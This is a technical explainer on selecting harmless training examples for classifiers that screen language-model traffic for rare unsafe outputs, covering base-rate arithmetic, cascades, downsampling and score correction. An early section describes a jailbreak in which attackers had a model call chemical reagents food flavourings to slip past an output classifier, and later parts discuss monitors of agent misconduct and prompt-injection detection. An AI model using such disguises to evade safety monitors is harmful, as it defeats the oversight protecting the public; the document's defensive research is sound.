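# Choosing negative training examples for classifiers that detect rare unsafe model outputs

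## Screening for rare unsafe outputs: the terms and the arithmetic

A screening classifier is a program that checks a language model's traffic for misuse or unsafe output, such as a request for help with a biological weapon or an answer that contains a working cyberattack. Nearly all traffic is harmless, and the content the classifier should catch may appear only once in thousands or hundreds of thousands of exchanges. The classifier learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Harmless examples are almost unlimited, so developers have to choose which ones to train on. Their choice affects how many false alarms the classifier raises and how much unsafe content it misses.

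### From score to flag

A classifier may read the user's prompt, the model's output, or the two together as an exchange. If it reads only one part, it can miss harm that is apparent only from the whole exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on an Anthropic system that used one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. Attackers told the model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, so the output looked innocent to a classifier that could not see the prompt. The team replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange.

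In each case the classifier produces a score, which should be higher the more likely the text is to be unsafe. The classifier flags any text that scores above a chosen threshold. The model described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories of harmful content.

A flag can trigger different responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several in one product. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and sends them to a slower model that can block the response. Other classifiers read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. A flag from one of these pauses delivery of the text to the user until a separate check confirms or dismisses the flag. Accounts that cross certain risk thresholds may receive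 deeper automated review and sometimes human review. A developer can also choose only to log a flag.

A cascade is an arrangement in which a classifier that needs little computation passes only suspicious cases to one that needs more. Cunningham and colleagues ran theirs on a month of live traffic without letting it act on the results. The first stage escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The first stage can raise far more false alarms than the last because each one only adds some computation, whereas a false alarm at the last stage denies a user a legitimate answer.

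### The terms and the formula

A positive is an example that the classifier should flag, and a negative is one that it should not. Both words describe the example itself, whatever the classifier makes of it. The base rate is the share of positives in some stated set: the training set, the test set or live traffic. Three further quantities describe how well a classifier does at a given threshold:

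- Recall is the share of positives that the classifier flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged examples that are positives.

The last two are easy to confuse. A false positive rate of 0.1% means that the classifier flags one in a thousand harmless exchanges, not that one in a thousand flags is wrong. When almost all exchanges are harmless, these mistaken flags can far outnumber the correct ones.

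The formula for precision follows from counting. Write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Out of N exchanges, πN are positives, and the classifier flags πrN of them. The other (1 − π)N are negatives, and it flags (1 − π)fN of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

*PhreshPhish* (2025), a paper on detecting phishing websites, gives the same formula and adds that a fixed classifier's precision falls as the base rate falls, while its recall and false positive rate do not depend on the base rate. Recall is calculated only from the positives and the false positive rate only from the negatives, so changing the ratio of positives to negatives changes neither.

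This holds only while the mix of negatives stays the same. A classifier that almost never flags requests for recipes may often flag questions from toxicology students, so its false positive rate depends on how many of each the test set contains. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends computing precision from a false positive rate that reflects the deployment's harmless traffic, and reporting it over a range of plausible base rates, since developers rarely know the true base rate precisely.

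### Ten million exchanges

In an invented example, a model handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are positives, a base rate of 0.001%. The classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 90 of the positives and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 negatives. Of roughly 10,090 flags, 90 are correct, so the precision is about 0.9%. A team that reviewed every flag would read about 112 exchanges for each positive it found.

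Catching all 100 positives would raise precision only to 1.0%, whereas cutting the false positive rate tenfold would raise it to 8.3%. For half of the flags to be correct, there could be no more than 90 false flags, matching the 90 true ones, which requires a false positive rate of about 0.0009%, or nine in a million. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that watches computer systems for break-ins, and concludes that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor.

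The same formula, rearranged, shows how selective a flag has to be:

precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × [r / f]

The left side is the odds that a flag is correct. These equal the odds that an exchange was positive before screening, multiplied by the ratio of recall to false positive rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that assess people's risk of violence, uses this relation to show that at a base rate of 1%, the ratio must be at least 99 for half of the flags to be correct. At the base rate in the illustration, the ratio must be at least 99,999.

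Published examples mostly assume much higher base rates. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict an AI agent's misconduct from its early steps, uses 8%. This is an estimate of the share of user queries that are malicious, which the paper uses in place of the unknown rate of misbehaviour by models. The table compares the worked example from *PreAct-Bench* with those from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* and the illustration above.

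| Example | Base rate | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PreAct-Bench* | 8% | 90% | 10% | 44% |
| *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* | 1% | 90% | 1% | 47.6% |
| *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* | 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 8.3% |
| *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* | 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | 47.4% |
| Ten million exchanges | 0.001% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
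| Ten million exchanges | 0.001% | 90% | 0.0009% | 50% |

Even a base rate of 8% was hard for the language models that *PreAct-Bench* tested as monitors. Gemma3-27B missed only 14% of the unethical cases, but at that base rate just 35% of its flags would be correct. About 90% of gpt-oss-120B's flags would be correct, but it missed 62% of the cases. No monitor tested had both a miss rate of 25% or less and a precision of 70% or more.

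How much precision a developer needs depends on what a flag does. Ten thousand false flags in 10 million exchanges may be tolerable if each one triggers a second automated check, but much less so if each one cuts off a user or goes to a human reviewer. A cascade also raises the base rate for its later stages. Suppose the first stage passes on 5.5% of the 10 million exchanges, including 95 of the 100 positives. The second stage then screens 550,000 exchanges with a base rate of 0.017%, about 17 times the original. But it will probably flag a larger share of the negatives than it would in ordinary traffic, because the first stage passes on only the negatives it scored as suspicious.

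### Why developers do not train on traffic as it comes

The simplest training set would be a large random sample of traffic with every exchange labelled. But labels cost money, and at a base rate of 0.001%, labellers would read 100,000 exchanges on average to find one positive. Developers therefore get positives in other ways, such as writing synthetic ones or searching traffic for likely cases.

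Training on such a slice would also waste most of the computation. Of every 100,000 training examples, 99,999 would be negatives, and most of those would be easy. Once a classifier reliably scores requests for recipes or spreadsheet formulas near zero, training on another thousand of them will change it very little.

Rarity can also leave most training batches without a positive example. A batch is a small group of examples, and the program adjusts the classifier after each one. Google's *Datasets*, a page from a machine learning course, gives the example of 200 sunflowers and 2 roses, where most batches of 20 contain no rose. In the ten-million illustration, at least 99% of batches of 1,000 would contain no positive.

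Dropping most of the negatives eases all of this, and there is a statistical reason to think it need not hurt the classifier much. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) argues that the information in such data depends on the number of positives, not the size of the full dataset, so one can keep every positive and discard many negatives. The risk is that the discarded negatives include most of those the classifier would get wrong. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% misclassifies one negative in a thousand, so a random sample of 10,000 negatives will contain only about ten such cases for it to learn from.

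Discarding negatives also makes the base rate in the training set differ from the base rate in the outside world. In Google's example, keeping one sunflower in 25 leaves 8 sunflowers and 2 roses, so the base rate of roses rises from 1% to 20% in the training set but stays at 1% outside it. The keep rate is the probability that a given negative enters the sample, here 4%. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports a similar gap for classifiers that judge conversations with a language model. In its training data, 3.6% of the pairs of prompt and response were harmful. The researchers raised this to 20% by repeating harmful pairs or dropping harmless ones, then tested the classifiers on data in which 3.7% were harmful.

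### Three ways to choose the negatives

In fixed downsampling, the developer draws one random subset of the negatives before training and uses it throughout. The method is simple and takes few resources, since only the chosen subset needs labels and storage, but the classifier is never trained on the remaining negatives.

Per-epoch resampling draws a new random subset of the negatives for each epoch, or pass of training. With a keep rate of 1% and a fixed sample, the classifier trains on the same 1% of the negatives in all ten epochs of a ten-epoch run. Resampling raises that share to about 9.6%, and the classifier sees most of those examples only once. Each epoch takes the same amount of computation, but the developer needs a larger pool of labelled negatives.

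A hard negative is a harmless example that resembles a positive or that the current classifier scores highly. Developers draw ordinary negatives at random from traffic, but in hard-negative mining they run the classifier over a large pool and add the highest-scoring supposed negatives to the training set. Some of these may be mislabelled positives, and training on them teaches the classifier to miss unsafe outputs.

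### Scale and order

The choice of negatives can change the scale of a classifier's scores, moving all of them up or down together. It can also change their order, so that different examples score highest.

Random downsampling is expected to change the scale of a classifier's scores. Suppose a classifier trained on Google's downsampled flower data gives three pictures scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 for being a rose. These are too high as probabilities, because roses were twenty times as common in training as they really are. A short formula based on the keep rate converts them to about 0.14, 0.04 and 0.004. The ranking stays the same, and converting a threshold of 0.5 to about 0.04 flags the same pictures. Google instead recommends correcting the scale during training, by counting each error on a remaining sunflower 25 times.

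Without correction, the distortion can be large. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies in classifiers built from many decision trees, and found that random downsampling raised it from 0.052 to 0.186. In *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) warn against automatically correcting this distortion with Platt's scaling, a popular method that fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. They think it may be appropriate if it would also have worked on a classifier trained on all the data.

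Rescaling the scores cannot correct a mistake in their order, because the higher score stays higher. If a pharmacist's harmless question scores higher than a real request for help with a poison, every threshold that catches the request also flags the question. Testing whether a new set of negatives has improved the order requires giving each classifier its own threshold, so that the false positive rates match, and then comparing recall. Cunningham and colleagues do something close to this when they set several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, before comparing how many attacks get through.

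Recent work on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, suggests that better negatives can help classifiers rank attacks above harmless examples. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) trained the same type of classifier on standard data and on data with matched negatives, which are harmless examples that closely resemble the attacks. It then measured how often each classifier scored an attack above its harmless twin. With matched negatives, the median rose from 0.92 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both classifiers scored close to 1 on the standard test, so that test did not reveal the difference.

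Such gains may not extend to kinds of negatives that are absent from the training set. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for prompt-injection detectors, reports that training on hard negatives removed false alarms on harmless inputs that followed curated, template-like patterns, but false alarms remained on harmless inputs from outside sources, which were closer to real security-related traffic.

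## Click prediction: keeping a fixed share of negatives and correcting the scores

The practice of keeping every positive and only some of the negatives is older than machine learning. Epidemiologists studying a rare disease examine the patients they can find (the cases) and a sample of people without the disease (the controls), because examining everyone would cost too much. They often analyse the results with logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a person by a weight and adds the products to a constant called the intercept. The total is the model's estimate of the logarithm of the odds of disease. A sample that is half cases makes the disease look far too common. *Surprise sampling* (2020) recounts that Anderson in 1972 and Prentice and Pyke in 1979 showed that a simple adjustment to the fitted model corrects this if the model has the correct form.

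*Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) urged political scientists to adopt the method. Its example was a dataset of every pair of countries in each year since the Second World War. Only 1,042 of the 303,814 entries (0.34%) were pairs at war. Most of the others were pairs such as Burkina Faso and St. Lucia, which have little to do with each other. King and Zeng argued that researchers could keep all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, save about 99% of the variable cost of collecting data, and reach nearly the same conclusions. They could then spend the savings on measuring the remaining pairs better.

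Their reason comes from the formula for the precision of a logistic regression, in which each pair contributes in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability of war. A pair with a probability of 10% contributes about 900 times as much as one with a probability of 0.01%, if their features are otherwise comparable. Wars tend to have higher predicted probabilities, so on average they carry more information. But a peaceful pair contributes as much as a war with the same predicted probability, which is an early argument for hard negatives.

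If a researcher keeps 1% of the peaceful pairs, or about 3,028, the odds of war in the data rise a hundredfold, from 0.0034 to 0.34. The researcher corrects for this by subtracting the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, from the fitted intercept and leaving the other weights alone. Lists of all wars are easy to find, so a researcher who doesn't know what share was kept can calculate it by dividing the odds of war in the world by the odds in the sample.

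### Deriving the correction

The adjustment follows from Bayes' rule. Let x stand for everything the classifier can see of an example. Among examples that look like x, sampling changes the odds of a positive as follows:

P(positive | x, kept) / P(negative | x, kept) = [P(positive | x) / P(negative | x)] × [P(kept | positive, x) / P(kept | negative, x)]

The left side is the odds in the training set, and the first ratio on the right is the true odds. If the developer keeps every positive, and keeps a negative x with probability k(x), the last ratio is 1 / k(x). Therefore

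true odds = training odds × k(x)

For a classifier that gives a score s, read as a probability in the training set, the corrected probability is

p = ks / (ks + 1 − s)

Fithian and Hastie (2013) give this derivation in *Local case-control sampling* for a constant keep rate and note that it also holds when the keep rate depends on x.

Suppose a group of similar exchanges contains one positive and 1,000 negatives, and the keep rate for negatives is 0.001. Sampling leaves the positive and, on average, one negative, so a classifier trained on the sample should give the group a score of 50%. The true probability is one in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

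| Training score | True probability at a keep rate of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.011% |
| 50% | 0.10% |
| 90% | 0.89% |
| 99% | 9.0% |
| 99.9% | 50% |
| 99.99% | 91% |

A developer who wants to flag only exchanges that are more likely than not to be unsafe must therefore set the threshold at 99.9%. Scores rounded to two decimal places are too coarse for that threshold. Log-odds are easier to work with because the correction always subtracts 6.9 from them.

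With a constant keep rate, the correction does not change the order of the scores, as in the flower example. A developer can therefore skip it if they need only a ranking, or if they set the threshold by measuring the false positive rate on ordinary traffic.

If the keep rate varies across negatives, uncorrected scores can rank examples in the wrong order. Suppose a developer keeps half of the harmless questions about toxicology but only one in a thousand harmless requests for recipes. A toxicology question with a training score of 40% then has a true probability of 25%, while a recipe request with a training score of 60% ranks higher but has a true probability of only 0.15%. Hard-negative mining also makes the keep rate vary, and the rates usually aren't recorded.

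### Facebook's click predictor

Online advertising also has few positives, since people click on few of the ads they see. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes a system that served over 750 million daily users and more than 1 million active advertisers. The model passed each showing of an ad through a set of decision trees and gave their outputs to a logistic regression. This combination beat either method alone by over 3%. Advertisers bid and paid for responses such as clicks, so Facebook needed the actual probability of a click to calculate the value of showing an ad.

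The team tried keep rates from 0.1 down to 0.0001. It measured accuracy by normalized entropy, which is the model's average log loss divided by the log loss from always predicting the overall click rate, so lower is better. The keep rate had a significant effect, and a rate of 0.025, or one negative in forty, worked best.

The team then corrected the scores. In its example, a click rate of 0.1% becomes roughly 10% after sampling at a keep rate of 0.01, and the model's predictions rise with it. For a prediction p and a keep rate w, the corrected prediction is

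q = p / (p + (1 − p) / w)

This is the formula derived above, with the top and bottom divided by the keep rate.

Oddly, an intermediate keep rate did best. Discarding negatives cannot add information, so one would expect accuracy to stay flat and then fall as the keep rate drops. All the rates in the range discard at least nine negatives in ten, so the result doesn't show how well a model trained on every negative would perform.

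One possible explanation builds on Fithian and Hastie's observation that logistic regression gives the most weight to examples with probabilities near 50%. Downsampling changes which examples those are. At a keep rate of 0.025, a training score of 50% corresponds to a true probability of 2.4%, much closer to the click rate of a typical ad. A model too simple to fit everything would then give more weight to the ads that matter. If this is right, the best keep rate for a screening classifier depends partly on the probability at which its developer wants it to flag outputs, and the developer has to find that rate by trial.

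### How much information the sample keeps

Correcting the scores does not recover the statistical precision lost by discarding negatives. The fitted weights would still vary more if the developer repeated the whole process with new data.

A simple case shows how much. Suppose a feature, such as the length of a message, has the same variance σ² among positives and negatives, and the developer wants to estimate the difference between the two averages. With n positives and m negatives for each positive, the variance of the estimate is

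σ²/n + σ²/(mn) = (σ²/n)(1 + 1/m)

Unlimited negatives would remove the second term of the variance, σ²/(mn), and leave σ²/n. The sample's efficiency is σ²/n divided by the variance with m negatives per positive, which equals m/(m + 1). The same fraction applies to logistic regression when the features have only small effects.

| Negatives per positive | Efficiency | Increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|
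| 1 | 50% | 41% |
| 4 | 80% | 12% |
| 10 | 91% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.5% |

In the illustration with 10 million exchanges and 100 positives, a keep rate of 0.001 leaves about 10,000 negatives, or 100 per positive. By this rule, discarding the other 99.9% of the negatives loses 1% of the information. Adding negatives could then reduce the standard error by only about half a percent. Halving it would take about 400 positives instead of 100.

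The rule assumes that the developer draws the negatives at random, that the model has the right form, and that no feature distinguishes positives from negatives well. A useful screening classifier violates the last assumption. In *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, Wang, Zhang and Wang derive a more general formula for the variance. Under this formula, the sample keeps a share of the full data's information about each kind of example equal to the share of negatives among the sampled examples of that kind. When the features have small effects, that share is about m/(m + 1) for every kind.

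When the effects are large, the share of information the sample keeps varies a great deal from region to region. The classifier in the illustration would flag only about ten of the 10,000 sampled negatives, alongside 90 of the positives. Negatives therefore make up a tenth of the sampled examples in the flagged region, and the sample keeps roughly a tenth of the information there, even though sampled negatives outnumber positives 100 to one overall. The developer will have to set the threshold in this region.

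### Keeping some negatives more often than others

Fithian and Hastie keep more of the negatives that resemble positives. They train a pilot model, a rough first classifier, and keep each example with a probability equal to the pilot's error on it. The sample keeps a harmless exchange with a pilot score of 0.9 nine times in ten, and one with a score of 0.001 once in a thousand. It also drops most of the positives that the pilot already scores highly. If the model has the right form and the pilot is good, the variance of the corrected estimate is exactly twice that of training on all the data, however small the sample. Keeping up to five times as many examples reduces the excess variance from 100% to 20%.

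Wang, Zhang and Wang keep all the positives and sample only the negatives. Their main theorem shows that when positives are very rare, the error of a model trained on the full data shrinks with the square root of the number of positives, not of the total number of examples. In a simulation, they increased the data a thousandfold, from 1,000 examples to 1 million, while the average number of positives rose only eightfold, from 32 to 256. The variance of the estimates fell about ninefold, from 0.169 to 0.018, which is close to the growth in positives rather than the growth in data.

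A further theorem covers what happens after sampling. As long as the remaining negatives still greatly outnumber the positives, the loss of precision vanishes as the dataset grows, and the developer gains little by choosing them cleverly. Once the two groups are of similar size, the loss is real and the choice matters. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a pilot model on a small sample with about as many positives as negatives.
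2. Keep every positive.
3. Score each negative with the pilot, and keep it with a probability that rises in proportion to its score. Set a minimum so that every negative has some chance of selection.
4. Record the keep rate of each negative in the sample.
5. Train the final model on the sample, using the recorded keep rates to undo the effect of sampling.

In theory, the best keep rate also depends on how much an example would change the model's parameters, but a rate based on the pilot score alone is easier to compute and still works better than uniform sampling.

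There are two ways to carry out the last step. Inverse-probability weighting counts the error on each negative 1/k(x) times, so that it also represents the similar negatives that the sample left out. Google's advice to count each error on a remaining sunflower 25 times is the same method with a constant keep rate. Log-odds correction instead adds the logarithm of 1/k(x) to the model's log-odds during training, so that the model learns the true odds directly, and leaves it out when the model is in use.

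Weighting and log-odds correction differ most on the easy negatives that rarely enter the sample. If one with a keep rate of 0.0001 is sampled, weighting counts it 10,000 times, and a handful of such examples can dominate training. Log-odds correction adds only 9.2 to its log-odds. Weighting also gives the least weight to the hard negatives, which the procedure is designed to collect. Wang, Zhang and Wang prove that log-odds correction never has a larger variance than weighting in very large samples, and that no method in a broad class does better.

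The simulated test data had 500,000 examples, with about 400 negatives for every positive. Keeping 0.2% to 2% of the negatives left about 0.8 to 8 per positive. Uneven sampling with log-odds correction generally had the smallest errors, and at the highest keep rate it came close to training on all the data. Deliberately making the pilot model moderately worse increased the errors of weighting much more than those of log-odds correction. When the pilot model was severely degraded, uniform sampling could beat uneven sampling because the keep rates favoured the wrong negatives.

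The test on real data used more than 300 billion ad impressions from ByteDance, with about 80 negatives for each click. The team didn't have enough storage for all the negatives, so it dropped 80% of them at random before the test. It then compared the methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. At overall keep rates of 1% to 5%, uneven sampling clearly beat uniform sampling, and weighting and log-odds correction differed only slightly. At keep rates of 0.1% to 0.8%, where clicks outnumbered the remaining negatives, uneven sampling led by less, but log-odds correction clearly beat weighting.

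These differences are small by the standards of safety work. According to the paper, an AUC gain of 0.0005 is enough to bring in significant revenue, and AUC varies by about 0.0001 between runs. AUC averages over all thresholds, while a screening classifier operates only where false positives are very rare, so the benefit there may be larger or smaller than these results suggest.

A more useful finding for other classifiers is that a moderate minimum keep rate, which mixed easy negatives with hard ones, gave the best results. The team tested minimums from one in a million, where the pilot score almost entirely determined which negatives were kept, up to a rate that gave all negatives the same chance of selection. According to the paper, engineers working on Facebook's search system had also found a mixture helpful.

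### Where the correction fails

Everything so far assumes that the model can represent the true relationship between the features and the odds. Fithian and Hastie use an invented disease to show what can happen when it can't. Eating oatmeal protects most people from the disease, but raises the risk from about 2% to more than 25% for the 10% of people with a family history of it. The model has one weight for oatmeal and one for family history, so it can't represent oatmeal's different effects on the two groups.

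When the model is trained on the whole population, it estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about four. This estimate depends mostly on people with a family history, since nobody else has much risk. When the model is trained on equal numbers of cases and controls, it estimates that oatmeal cuts the odds by more than half. Sampling has raised the apparent risk of people with no family history who avoid oatmeal from 0.7% to 24%, so they now affect the fit too. Adjusting the intercept cannot correct this, because the weight for oatmeal has changed sign. Keeping a fixed share of negatives preserves the order of scores that a classifier has already learned, but the wrong kind of model may learn a different order when trained on the sample.

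Inverse-probability weighting has an advantage here because the weighted errors in the sample add up, on average, to the errors on the full data. With enough examples, the model therefore learns the same parameters as it would from the full data. A developer has to choose between log-odds correction, which is more precise, and weighting, which is more robust. Wang, Zhang and Wang tested logistic regression on data from increasingly non-linear models. Their corrected method remained the best under mild departures, but every sampling method failed under severe ones. A deep network can represent far more relationships than a logistic regression, but experiments are needed to show how well it learns from a reduced set of negatives.

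Their theory also assumes that a positive remains unlikely whatever the features are. In the paper's first example, phoning while driving greatly increases the chance of a crash, but most drivers who do it still do not crash, so the assumption holds. In its second, infection during the COVID-19 pandemic was rare in the population but common among people who lived with an infected relative, so the assumption fails. For a screening classifier, the assumption can hold or fail depending on the input. A question about a pathogen is probably harmless even if it is much more suspicious than a question about a recipe, but a detailed request for help in releasing a pathogen is probably harmful.

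The formula also requires known keep rates. If a developer draws negatives at random from a log, the keep rate is the number drawn divided by the number available. If the negatives come from keyword searches, public datasets or staff who write examples by hand, k(x) is unknown. Getting every keep rate wrong by the same factor makes the probabilities wrong but doesn't change how the examples rank, whereas an error that differs between kinds of negative can change the ranking too. King and Zeng's method for recovering a constant keep rate needs the true base rate, which the developer of a screening classifier seldom has.

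Positives raise the same difficulty. If the developer keeps a positive x with probability h(x), the correction becomes

true odds = training odds × k(x) / h(x)

Real attacks that the developer never found reduce h(x) by an amount that is hard to measure, and h(x) has no clear meaning for synthetic positives. King and Zeng describe a related problem in medicine, where a researcher compares liver cancer patients from a hospital with a random sample of healthy people. Besides having cancer, the patients sought care, found the right specialist and took the right tests, and the model may treat those differences as signs of cancer. One remedy is to choose controls from people who took the same tests and turned out to be healthy. Similarly, a classifier whose positives all come from hired testers and whose negatives all come from customers may learn to recognise the testers' style.

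Scores can't be corrected for a group of negatives whose keep rate is zero. If a developer removes every harmless toxicology question from the training set, only positives remain among the toxicology questions, so their training odds are infinite. Correcting those odds would mean multiplying infinity by zero, which is undefined, and weighting the examples would mean dividing by zero. King and Zeng criticise a milder version of this problem in studies that keep only "politically relevant" pairs of countries, such as neighbours or pairs that include a major power. Those studies' conclusions can be sound for the pairs they keep, but are biased when applied to all pairs.

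## Rare image classes: a fixed sample of negatives or a new one each epoch

The theory behind click prediction suggests that developers can discard most of their negatives with little loss of accuracy, but it assumes that the model's features are fixed and its form is correct. In *Background Splitting*, Mullapudi, Poms and colleagues (2020) discarded negatives when training deep image classifiers, which learn their own features, and accuracy usually fell. They used the same sample of negatives throughout training, but a developer could draw a new one for each epoch.

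### Training on fewer background images

The images came from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs with 579,184 training images in 5,089 categories. The team picked 100 categories for the classifier to recognise and relabelled all the others as "background". Background images made up 98.3% of the training set, and the 100 categories averaged about 98 images each, or 0.017% of the total. In the downsampling experiment, the team kept every training image in the 100 categories but only 25%, 5% or 1% of the background images. They kept all the background images in the test set.

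The experiment compared three training methods. Ordinary fine-tuning starts with a network trained on ImageNet, a general collection of labelled photographs, and continues training it on the new images. LDAM also adjusts the training errors to give rare categories more weight. LWS trains on the images in their original proportions, then adjusts the network's final layer to treat the categories more equally.

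The table gives two scores for each method, both averaged over the 100 categories and on a scale from 0 to 100. The first, average precision, is precision averaged over all levels of recall. It depends only on how the classifier ranks the test images and on the base rate of the test set. The second, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, computed after the classifier has assigned each image to a single category.

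| Background images kept | Background share of training set | Fine-tuning | LDAM | LWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.3% | 38.3 / 38.4 | 24.7 / 21.1 | 35.5 / 36.6 |
| 25% | 93.5% | 36.3 / 32.5 | 13.2 / 2.7 | 38.8 / 39.1 |
| 5% | 74.3% | 27.9 / 22.4 | 14.8 / 3.3 | 12.7 / 3.8 |
| 1% | 36.6% | 23.5 / 18.7 | 23.0 / 5.7 | 15.0 / 3.9 |

Training on fewer background images nearly always raised recall but reduced precision so much that both scores fell. The exception was LWS with 25% of the background, which did slightly better than LWS with all of it. LWS was the strongest method on the original dataset, where no background category dominates, so a smaller background may suit it. But if so, it is odd that its average precision fell to 12.7 with only 5% of the background.

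Downsampling inflates scores, which probably explains some of the fall in F1. LDAM with 1% of the background looks like an example, because its average precision was close to the original while its F1 fell by almost three-quarters. The score correction used in click prediction would partly undo this inflation.

Score correction would barely improve average precision. With fine-tuning, average precision fell by 15 points when the team kept 1% of the background, so the network had become worse at ranking the images. It fell by only 2 points when the team kept 25%, which might be an acceptable loss for a training set about a quarter of the size.

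The number of training updates may also explain part of the loss. The smallest training set had about 15,500 images. If every network trained for the same number of epochs, the one with the smallest set made about 1/37 as many updates as the one with the full set.

### Why the efficiency rule does not protect a network

Fine-tuning lost 39% of its average precision with the smallest sample, even though that sample had about 58 background images for each image of an average category. At that ratio, the m/(m + 1) rule for simple models predicts that the sample should keep about 98% of the information in the full dataset.

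The rule is too optimistic for any classifier that separates positives from negatives well, and a flexible network adds another problem. A logistic regression that uses message length has one weight for length, and every negative helps estimate it, whatever the message is about. A deep network has millions of parameters and can learn a different response to each kind of image, so training on photographs of gulls has little effect on how it scores moss. If the training set contains no moss, the network's score for moss depends on which training images the moss resembles, and those may be positives.

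The iNaturalist background has 4,989 categories with an average of 114 images each. A 1% sample has a 32% chance of missing a category of average size and an 82% chance of missing one with 20 images.

The method that gives *Background Splitting* its name indirectly supports this explanation. The team used a network trained on ImageNet to label every photograph with one of 1,000 everyday categories. The new classifier then learned to predict both these labels and the 100 rare categories, so it had to distinguish different kinds of background. Together with a fixed score for the background category, this raised average precision from 38.3 to 47.2 without new images or human labels.

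The extra labels helped only when they were meaningful. With the fixed background score alone, average precision was 41.1. Adding random labels reduced it to 37.2, whereas adding labels from clusters of similar images raised it to 45.9. The benefit was largest for classifiers that detected a single category, where 99.98% of the images were background and average precision rose from 10.6 to 52.9.

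*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* reports a related problem in classifiers built from decision trees, where the damage from random undersampling grows steeply as positives become rarer. In its most extreme case, with about 70 negatives for each positive, the paper attributes the damage mainly to how few examples remain.

*Optimal Downsampling for Imbalanced Classification with Generalized Linear Models* (2024) develops its theory for a family of simple models that includes logistic regression, but argues that the basic insight should carry over to neural networks, whose output layer often has the same form. That argument is strongest when the rest of the network stays fixed. When Mullapudi and colleagues trained only the final layer, average precision was 25.5, compared with 38.3 when they trained the whole network. Much of the accuracy therefore came from features that the network learned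 from the new images, including the background images. A probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it monitors, leaves that model unchanged, so it is closer to the simple models that the theory covers.

### Evidence for discarding negatives

In *Throwing away data improves worst-class error in imbalanced classification*, Arjovsky, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2022) reach the opposite conclusion about the value of extra negatives, and recommend discarding examples from the larger class until the two classes are the same size. They measure worst-class error, which is the larger of the share of positives that the classifier misses and the share of negatives that it flags.

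Their proof concerns a classifier that sees one number per example and chooses a threshold. In training, all the negatives lie below all the positives, and the classifier puts the threshold halfway between the highest negative and the lowest positive. A larger sample of negatives tends to include a higher one, which pushes the threshold towards the positives, so the classifier misses more positives in new data. Discarding most of the negatives moves the threshold back towards the middle.

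The size of the effect depends on how often extreme values occur. For Laplace distributions, which have long tails, 100 negatives per positive raise the threshold by about 2.3 times the distribution's scale, and the worst-class error grows by a factor of roughly 10, ignoring constants. For normal distributions the factor is only about 1.5, and for uniform distributions the two methods converge to the same threshold. In simulations with one or ten features, discarding negatives never increased the worst-class error.

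This result matters less for a screening classifier than it seems to. With only one feature, discarding negatives moves the threshold but cannot improve the order of the examples, and a developer can move the threshold directly after training on all the data. Worst-class error also ignores the base rate, so a 5% false positive rate counts the same as missing 5% of the positives. In the illustration with 10 million exchanges and 100 positives, a classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate has a worst-class error of 10% and flags about 10,000 harmless exchanges. One with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate has a lower worst-class error, 5%, but flags about 500,000 harmless exchanges.

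Experiments on text give mixed results. Zhang, Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *A Study of the Class Imbalance Problem in Abusive Language Detection*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on eight datasets of online comments. The smallest class made up 4% to 13% of each dataset. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for all classes, including the harmless one.

Randomly discarding examples from the larger classes improved macro F1 on three of the eight datasets, while repeating examples from the smaller classes improved it on seven. Discarding helped on one of the five two-class datasets, by 1.4 points, which was less than the typical variation between runs. It helped more on two datasets with several classes, by 1.7 and 1.9 points. In the dataset with the 1.9-point gain, 77% of the texts were offensive, so discarding mostly removed examples that a moderator would want to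 flag.

Repeating positives has the advantage of keeping every negative in the training set. *A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance* (2022) reports that it also beat discarding negatives in several other comparisons of deep networks, on both images and text. *Data Optimization in Deep Learning* (2023), however, finds no consensus in the wider literature on which works better.

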